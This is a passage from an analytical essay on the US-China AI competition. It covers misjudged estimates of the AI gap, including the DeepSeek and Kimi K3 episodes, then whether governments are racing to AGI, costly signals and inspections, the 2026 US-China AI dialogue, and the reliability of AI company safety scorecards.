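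David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave estimates a year apart, which appear in PolitiFact and in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The table also includes a judgement from the think tank CSIS, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), and the analyst Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress (Chan). Stanford University's view comes from Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* describes a report in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute reacted to the model. The newest estimate is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

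| Date | Claimed American lead | Closest measurement | Rating of Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late 2024 | Schmidt: 24–30 months | 14 months at most (Epoch AI) | Too low |
| Before September 2024 | OpenAI to officials: 4–6 months over all competitors | R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by 4 months | About right |
| November 2024 | Schmidt: the US is falling behind | American models led throughout (Epoch AI) | Too high |
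| March 2025 | CSIS: DeepSeek comparable to mid-2024 American models | 7 months on average, 2023–25 (Epoch AI) | About right |
| March 2025 | OpenAI representative: 6–36 months | The same | Too low at the upper end |
| June 2025 | Sacks: 3–6 months | 6–10 months for open models on cyber (AISI) | Slightly too high |
| Early 2026 | Stanford: "effectively closed" | 8 months (CAISI) | Too high, unless percentages are the right measure |
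| April 2026 | Chan: several months or more | 8 months (CAISI) | About right, but vague |
| June 2026 | Sacks: 6–9 months | 4–7 months on cyber (AISI), 8 months overall (CAISI) | About right |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk: China has caught up | Well behind on cyber (UK AISI and CAISI) | Too high |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware: may grow to 9 months | 6–7 months (Epoch AI, quoted in Tom's Hardware) | Too early to tell |

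Like the famous cases from earlier technology races, these claims are not a fair sample, so the table can't be used to estimate an error rate. Several of the speakers also had something to gain. Sacks, for example, used the arrival of Kimi K3 to argue against heavy regulation of American developers, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Intelligence agencies' estimates would be a better sample, but they are secret. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Chinese and Japanese developers had closed in faster than the agencies anticipated, which suggests that the agencies had underrated those developers too.

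### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek was already known and well resourced. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, used machine learning to trade shares, and by mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced for AI. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had that many, all large technology firms. DeepSeek had also published papers on its V2 model in May 2024 and its V3 model that December.

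The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists other signs. Chinese media had been profiling the company since 2023, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024. The article partly concedes that these signs were much easier to pick out afterwards. An analyst watching China in 2023 would have seen glowing profiles of many companies that never achieved much.

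Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many American developers, still said they were surprised when R1 appeared on 20 January 2025. CSIS argues that neither its performance nor its cost should have surprised them. Epoch AI had estimated that each year, better methods cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance to about a third, so some developer was bound to match the models of mid-2024 for much less money. The surprise was that a Chinese laboratory did it, with a team trained almost entirely in China.

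OpenAI's briefing fits this account. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later, at the short end of the four to six months OpenAI had predicted. Mulligan nevertheless said that DeepSeek had stunned both government and industry. OpenAI had estimated its lead fairly well but had not expected DeepSeek to be the one to close it.

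On 27 January, a week after the release, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. Many investors apparently reasoned that if good models were cheap to train, developers would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by March.

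Much of the alarm was about a figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek reported in its paper on V3, the model on which R1 was built, that training had taken 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which it priced at $2 each. The figure is an estimated rent for the final training run. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, failed runs, the cost of buying chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. That figure is no better a measure of what one model cost, because the servers could be used for many models and for trading shares.

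People also drew the wrong conclusion about export controls from DeepSeek's chips. When the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, officials underrated Nvidia, expecting it to need years to design a new chip that complied. Instead, Nvidia reduced the speed at which its existing chips exchanged data, partly by blowing fuses built into them, and went on selling them. The government had recognised the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the modified chips until October 2023. DeepSeek could therefore have bought its H800s legally, and its success reveals little about how well the stricter rules would work.

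Nearly two years later, the early conclusions about DeepSeek have fared as follows.

| Early conclusion | How it held up |
|---|---|
| The results were Chinese propaganda | False. American researchers soon reproduced some of them |
| DeepSeek only copied | Mostly false. American firms had already found some of its methods, but others were new |
| A leading model costs about $6 million | Misleading, because the figure covered one training run |
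| Export controls had failed | Partly true of the 2022 rules |
| Developers no longer need many advanced chips | Contradicted by later shortages |
| Chinese laboratories can innovate | True |
| China had caught up | False for the rest of 2025 on Epoch AI's index |

People who called R1 propaganda or theft may have been showing the ultimate attribution error, the tendency to explain away a rival's success. But the suspicion of copying had some basis. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, though several of those laboratories deny this. Access to chips has also continued to matter. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had lost access to some of its computing power.

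### Did overrating follow?

The errors in the table mostly follow the expected order. The two claims that rated Chinese developers too low date from March 2025 or earlier, and three of the four that rated them too high came after R1. But Schmidt is the only person in the table who clearly made both errors, and he changed his mind two months before R1. The other claims come from different people, so they cannot show whether the people who underrated DeepSeek later overrated its successors.

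Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, caused a second wave of excitement. It topped Arena's coding leaderboard, where users vote for the answers they prefer. Fedasiuk wrote that the old belief in a gap of six to eight months had collapsed. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that the gap between open and closed models had fallen from ten months to four and would soon disappear.

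A week after the release, the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. When the testers gave the models 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser to exploit, the leading American models gained full control on an average of 20, and K3 on none. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated more broadly that the model was at least four months behind, and guessed six.

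By late November, Padmanabhuni's prediction looked poor. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow to nine months, from between three and six, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American laboratories had become better at preventing distillation. Some of the apparent widening came from changes to Artificial Analysis's index. But predicting that the gap would keep shrinking at the same pace had meant assuming that American developers and officials would not respond.

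People may also overrate Chinese developers because of when they judge them. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open model revives talk that the gap is smaller than ever. Suppose that American models improve steadily and that a Chinese laboratory releases a new model every six months, each four months behind on the day it appears. The lag then grows to ten months just before the next release, and averages seven. Anyone who judges the lag only on release days will consistently underestimate the average by three months, even without prejudice. AISI's figures have the same limitation, because they compare release dates and so measure each model's lag at its smallest.

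Other errors are closer to noise. In the same month, some well-informed people concluded from K3 that China had caught up, and others that it was six months behind. Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same data, because they meant different things by "gap".

### Google, Meta and xAI

Observers have also judged Western companies too hastily. On 8 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. Investors were right that Google was behind, but one wrong answer in an advertisement was poor evidence of what its researchers could do. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index with 154, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The fall in share price doesn't show what investors expected of Google's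 models, since they may have been worrying mainly about competition for its search business.

Observers overrated Meta's Llama 4 for a few days in April 2025. One version reached second place on Arena's leaderboard, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one to the public. Developers were soon disappointed, which is consistent with Epoch AI's index, where Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7, below both DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 (136.5) and an Anthropic model from October 2024 (134.1).

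Even an accurate judgement of a developer's competence can be out of date by its next release. Critics who concluded in 2025 that Meta could no longer compete were wrong within a year. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, almost the same as an Anthropic model from February. The critics may still have judged the company correctly at the time, because Meta had since reorganised its AI work under a new chief, Alexandr Wang.

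Observers can easily overrate Elon Musk's xAI if they judge it by its hardware. Musk promoted Grok 3 in February 2025 as the smartest AI on Earth. Grok 3 scored 138.7 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below DeepSeek's R1 (139.3), although Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power to train it. In July, Grok 4 scored 147.4, a lead over OpenAI's o3 (146.8) that was well within the margin of error. A month later OpenAI passed Grok 4 with GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks took about an eighth as much computing power to train.

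These estimates of computing power are uncertain, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. R1 may also have benefited from distillation. But if the figures are roughly right, xAI had unusually large computing power and used it less efficiently than its rivals, so observers who judged it by its number of chips would have expected better models than it produced. Grok 4 would still have surprised anyone who dismissed the company after Grok 3.

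Observers who took bad releases from Google and Meta as a guide to the long run were too pessimistic. Musk was too optimistic about Grok 3, but he had a commercial interest in promoting it. These are only a few well-known episodes, but they are evidence against the idea that observers underrate only foreign rivals.

### Betting on the best model

Prediction markets could provide a fairer test, because traders state probabilities in advance. Polymarket, one of the largest, has offered monthly contracts on which company will have the best AI model, and has generally used Arena's leaderboard to decide the winner. It is unclear how well calibrated these contracts have been.

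Even a complete record would take years to become informative. Suppose the favourite's price was 80% at the start of each of 24 months. If that price was accurate, the favourite should win about 19 times, but chance could easily produce anything from 15 to 23 wins. The months are also not independent, because a leading model often stays in front until somebody releases a better one. Two years of contracts might therefore contain only five or six changes of leader.

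Traders can also do well by betting that nothing will change. If the leader keeps its place in five months out of six, a forecaster who always gives it a probability of 5/6 will have a Brier score of 5/36, or about 0.14, without knowing anything about the companies. The market's prices would have to beat that score, preferably several months ahead, before we could conclude that traders have insight into which developers are most competent.

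The contracts also depend on one definition of "best". Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard in the same week that government testers found it far behind at hacking, so a trader could have predicted the contract's outcome correctly and still misjudged the gap. Epoch AI's index has this problem too. In one edition, Gemini 3 Pro scored two points more than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, but in a later edition, after Epoch AI had added more results, GPT-5.2 led by a fraction of a point.

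## Can outsiders tell whether a government is racing to build advanced AI?

Chinese AI models may be only months behind American ones, but outsiders can't tell from that gap what the Chinese government is trying to build. Governments compete over AI in many ways, from chips to robots. In a stricter sense, a government is racing only if it tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals and accepts extra cost or danger to do so. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would be far more capable than that.

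In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe that the dominant view in American politics at the time was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Because "race" can refer to either pursuit, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a race is under way.

### Statements, budgets and organisation

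The American government says it is racing. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said of military AI that "speed wins". But senators and lobbyists have also cited the race to argue against regulating AI companies, so such statements may be aimed at voters and legislators more than at China. American conduct has been less consistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win would be unlikely to do that.

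Budgets are harder to fake than statements, but they reflect what a country can afford as well as what it wants. In his April 2026 testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Alibaba's yearly figure is about a ninth of the average for the four American companies. That gap could mean that the Chinese government does not care about AGI, or that it cares a great deal but cannot get the chips or the capital. These are also company budgets, and companies have their own reasons to spend.

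Outsiders may learn more from how the work is organised. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, put scientists and materials under military control and kept the work secret. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet in AI that matches the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Katzke and Futerman argue that outsiders could easily distinguish a state superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it would be separate from the rest of the economy. That seems too optimistic, because a government could let private companies do most of the work and take control late. Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and they fund the work partly by selling chatbots.

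### Signals a racing state would not send

Any government can claim to be peaceful, so observers look for costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive government would not find worth imitating. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of these signals in 1997. He distinguished sunk costs, which a government bears whatever it does later, from tying hands, which harms the government only if it breaks its word.

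Suppose a government can invite foreign inspectors into its data centres, and they are certain to find any secret AGI project. The table shows what the government gains or loses by inviting them instead of refusing inspection.

| | Restrained government | Racing government |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption and leaked secrets | −2 | −2 |
| Rival slows down in return | +5 | 0 |
| Secret project has to stop | 0 | −6 |
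| Total | +3 | −8 |

The restrained government accepts and the racing one refuses, so a rival can tell them apart. The inspectors don't need to be perfect. If they find a hidden project with probability d, a racing government that lets them in expects to gain

−2 + 5(1 − d) − 6d = 3 − 11d

This is negative when d is above 3/11, or about 27%. Below that, a racing government would also accept and hope to escape detection, so accepting would no longer distinguish it from a restrained one.

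Inspection works here because it hurts the racing government more than the restrained one. A sunk cost, such as a fixed payment into an international safety fund, would not work. If each government had to pay 4 to be believed and gained 5 from being believed, both would pay. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows that the problem is worse when the winner could dominate the world. A government that plans to dominate others gains more from being trusted, because nobody attacks it before it is ready. Any payment large enough to deter it would already deter the restrained government. A large donation to safety research, or an expensive summit, is therefore poor evidence of restraint.

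### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued that great powers cannot be confident about each other's intentions. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have good reasons to hide them. Weapons rarely reveal them, since most can serve both attack and defence. Membership of international institutions does not reveal them either, since aggressive states can join too. Even a government that knew its rival's present intentions could not know what the rival would intend later, because leaders and their circumstances change.

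Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and others replied in the same journal. They argued, among other things, that governments do not need certainty, because they can act on probabilities, which evidence can change. Kydd had earlier argued that Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West with costly signals. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each let the other's inspectors onto its territory. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops. Rosato thought American officials nevertheless remained wary until Soviet power declined.

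How much certainty a government needs depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of a treaty to slow AI development, a government should slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Evidence that raised its estimate from 60% to 75% would change its decision, even though it would still be far from certain. But suppose the government gains 1 by slowing down if the rival is honest and loses 99 if the rival is cheating. It should then slow down only if it is more than 99% sure the rival is honest, and evidence about intentions is rarely that good. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting world dominance think the stakes are like this. If they are right, Rosato's argument is strongest, and inspections that limit what a rival can do are more useful than any evidence of what it wants.

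### Is China racing?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report contained no evidence that China was racing to AGI. The usual argument that a race exists relies more on incentives than on what China has done. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage". If he is right, a rational government that understood this would want to get it first.

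Katzke and Futerman note that this argument fails if the government does not believe that superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An American who is convinced that AGI is near, and assumes that Chinese leaders must be too, may be projecting their own view onto them. Evidence that Beijing had passed up a chance to move faster would count against the argument, and there is some. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably not turn chips away, though one preparing for a longer race might accept a delay to build up its own chipmakers.

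Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI, but want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. He cited the national AI development plan of 2017 and the more recent national "AI Plus" initiative, which promote AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. He also noted that many of China's best models are released for free and that the latest Five-Year Plan prioritises robots. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

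Public plans are only moderate evidence of whether a government is racing to build AGI, because a racing government might keep AGI out of them. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it. Suppose an analyst thinks Beijing is as likely to be racing as not, and that its plans would omit AGI 60% of the time if it were racing and 90% if it were not. Finding no mention of AGI in the plans should then lower the analyst's estimate that Beijing is racing from 50% to 40%.

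Some of Chan's own evidence supports the view that China is racing to build AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it. He describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Domestic chips would be useful for AGI, but also for factories, phones and weapons. Chan also attributes China's approach partly to its shortage of chips and capital. If he is right, ending the shortage might change Beijing's aims.

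Chan's view would look wrong if Beijing moved leading researchers and chips into a single restricted laboratory, stopped companies from publishing their best models on security grounds, or set a date for AGI. It could also be tested if Chinese companies gained access to a much larger supply of advanced chips. If the government then directed most of them to a few enormous training runs, a lack of chips, rather than choice, would explain much of its earlier restraint. Chan's explanation would look better if the chips mostly went to hospitals, factories and customer service.

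Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, looks instead at who is making the claim. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has something to gain, and that some of those involved probably believe what they say. This is a good reason to discount the claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Germany had a uranium project, even though the scientists who warned of it wanted an American one. Official Chinese documents setting out a race to AGI would count against his account, as would evidence of one from people with no stake in American policy.

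The public evidence favours Chan's view of what Beijing is doing now, but it cannot rule out a secret programme and reveals little about what Chinese leaders would do if they became convinced that AGI was close. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public", and warn that it may start if Americans keep insisting that it has. Forecasts that China will race could therefore be partly self-fulfilling.

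### How American companies look from China

Chinese observers have to judge American intentions too. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed all human players at the board game Go. The researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power and treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

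This looks like the mistake of seeing too much central control. Google developed AlphaGo for its own reasons, and OpenAI's disputes with California show that American authorities and companies often want different things. But the Chinese researchers may have been right about capability. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and could probably obtain much more from them in a crisis. Military researchers' funding may depend on stressing foreign threats, so their writings may not reflect what China's leaders believe.

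A Chinese analyst who judged the United States by the methods American analysts use on China would probably conclude that it was racing. American officials say it is, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and the US armed forces are buying the resulting systems. Americans who reply that most of this is commerce and political rhetoric should consider that the same may be true of China.

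Arbel and Tokson worry about a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like threats to the other. They argue that each government's investment signals aggressive intent to its rival, whose response then seems to confirm the first government's fears. If so, both sides will tend to err towards suspicion, and comparing American estimates with Chinese ones will not reveal the bias.

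### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against any opponent indefinitely. They accept that such an advantage may prove impossible and that a rival might start a war to prevent it. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even with such an advantage, so a government could race at full speed and still show restraint in this sense.

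Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that deters a government today may not deter it once it is far more powerful. Intentions also change, through elections or because power itself changes what leaders want.

Tying hands runs into the first problem. Suppose that an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It would break the promise. The loss might be this small because American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish the United States once it was dominant. If the loss were 100 or more, even an aggressive government would keep its promise. In Patell and Guest's basic model, aggressive and restrained governments would then make the same promise, so a rival couldn't tell them apart but would be safe with either. This partly answers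 Rosato, because it shows that a government can sometimes reassure a rival without revealing its intentions.

The United States could give itself more to lose by attacking a rival if it kept many of its AI chips in another country and used them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a switch that would cut the power to military data centres after an American first strike. Each side would have a reason to fool the sensors that trigger these weapons and the switch. A government made rich by AI might also not mind losing the chips held abroad, or might take them back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such measures today.

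Their more practical proposals offer weaker guarantees. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons derived from AI. Stronger guarantees would require AI systems that reliably refused to help attack a rival. Nobody knows how to build these, and the rival would also need to know that no other powerful systems were hidden. Some measures could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might lead a rival to think the weapons were nearly finished.

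Modest reassurance could still be enough to prevent a war, because a rival is probably unsure whether the threat is real. Suppose the rival sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of disaster. If the rival counts the disaster as a loss of 100 and a war to prevent it as a loss of 20, it should attack only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. Reducing the last probability from 50% to 40% lowers that chance to 19%, which is just enough to prevent the war. If the rival were certain of the first two points, the last probability would have to fall below 20%.

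### When a true warning looks like a trick

A developer that finds evidence of danger may want its rivals to slow down as well, but they may suspect it of trying to hold them back. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, two competing AI laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

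The model has two main results. The first, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap, is that laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The second is that a laboratory can destroy trust in the evidence it shares if it discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

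A simplified example (not from the paper) shows how both can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. An honest laboratory issues a warning 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. After a warning, the probability of danger is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If the laboratory and its rival would stop together at 30%, but neither would stop alone below 60%, the warning changes nothing unless they can coordinate. Now suppose the laboratory still warns 90% of the time if the model is dangerous, but also warns 60% of the time if it is safe, to slow its rival. A warning then raises the probability of danger only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or 14%. This is below 30%, so the rival would not stop even if they could coordinate.

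The rival is being rational, because 14% is the correct estimate if the laboratory exaggerates that often. But if it wrongly suspects an honest laboratory of exaggerating, it will underrate the danger each time it receives a warning. Independent testers whom both laboratories trust could help.

The model describes laboratories, so applying it to governments is an extrapolation. The problem could be worse between the United States and China because they have less access to each other's systems. Chinese officials who regard American companies as part of the state may take Sam Altman's call for a treaty to slow AI development as an attempt to preserve an American lead. An American warning would probably persuade them more if Chinese engineers could reproduce the dangerous behaviour in their own models.

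### The US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

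Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* discussed details the plan left open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger for using the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Chan expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

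On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

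None of this reveals much about whether either government is racing. A racing government would also want to prevent an accident from starting a war, and it could exchange general testing methods without slowing down. Trump agreed to the channel while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The first alert could be more informative, especially if a government admitted to a serious incident that its rival had not discovered. Such an admission would embarrass its developers and might expose what their models could do. If the government also let the other side's experts examine the model, it would be accepting something closer to an inspection.

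## How trustworthy are the safety scores given to AI companies?

Several organisations score AI companies on how well they manage the risks of their models. Journalists report the results as rankings, and buyers and legislators can use them without reading hundreds of pages of company documents. A score is reliable if another careful group of reviewers would have given a similar one. It is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A score can be reliable without being valid, for example if every reviewer gives high marks to a well-written policy that the company ignores.

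### How two scorecards work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a new edition about every six months. For the summer 2026 edition, it chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release, and sorted them into six domains. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts on machine learning and AI policy.

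Each expert gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a B is 3 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, scores only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to 12 frameworks. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

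One researcher scored how each framework deals with identifying, analysing and treating risks, and a second scored governance. Two others reviewed all the scores, and the group revised them until few disagreements remained. The overall score is an average of these four dimensions, weighted equally. The group scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy and finished before Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, so most of the group's evidence is a year older than the institute's.

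| Company | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | – |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | – |

SaferAI scored the other seven companies between 8% (Cohere) and 24% (G42), and the median of all twelve was 18%. G42 came third, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

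These low percentages partly reflect a demanding standard. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score 51%. In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies against 42 practices that the British government had just recommended, and gave Anthropic 82%. Anthropic's 2025 score was less than half that because the two groups used different standards, not because the company had become less than half as safe. An absolute score therefore means little unless readers know what a perfect score would require.

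### Would other reviewers have given the same grades?

Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent reviewers agree when they score the same evidence. Nobody outside the institute can calculate it for the index, because the published averages don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. If a company averages 2.0 in a domain, all seven reviewers may have given it a C, or three may have given it a B, one a C and three a D.

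The formula used earlier to separate skill from luck applies here too, with disagreement between reviewers taking the place of luck:

reliability = variance between companies / (variance between companies + variance between reviewers / number of reviewers)

The nine published scores have a variance of about 0.7, which includes both real differences between companies and reviewer disagreement that averaging did not remove. The estimates here assume, for simplicity, that all seven reviewers graded everything. If their grades for a given company had a standard deviation of half a grade point, the reliability of the scores would be about 95%. If the standard deviation were a full point, it would be about 80%, and chance differences of half a point between two companies' averages would be common. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI could then be luck, but its lead of 2.01 over xAI almost certainly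 could not. The index is therefore probably reliable about which companies are near the top and bottom, but much less so about the order of neighbours such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart.

Reviewers can also agree on every fact and still give different grades, because they choose their own weights. Suppose two reviewers both give a company a B (3 points) on safety benchmarks and an F (0 points) for its handling of real incidents. The reviewer who puts 70% of the weight on benchmarks will give it 2.1 overall, and the one who puts 30% on them will give it 0.9.

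The reviewers' published comments suggest that they did apply different standards. Anthropic was the only company whose military work they explicitly counted against it, although the institute found that five of the other companies were also pursuing defence partnerships. Some reviewers found too little to grade in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation.

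Averaging the reviewers' grades does not remove a view that they all share. The panel included the president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who started a well-known public statement on AI risk. Experts who worry less about extreme risks might have given every company a higher grade. This would matter to a reader judging whether a C+ is good enough, but not necessarily to one who only wants to compare companies.

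Reviewers may also be showing a halo effect, since they know which company they are grading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in all six domains. The three companies may be better at everything, but SaferAI's results were less uniform. It ranked Google DeepMind fourth of twelve for how it plans to treat risks and tenth for governance.

SaferAI's own scores do not measure inter-rater reliability either, because the two later reviewers started from a colleague's score, and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores (12 frameworks times 65 criteria), so anyone can score the same passages without looking at the published scores and then calculate the agreement.

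Alaga and colleagues' *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading frameworks from A to F. One suggested way to apply the rubric is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and then grade again. The first round would provide the independent grades needed to calculate reliability. The Future of Life Institute could get much of the same benefit by publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously.

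### How much the grades move between editions

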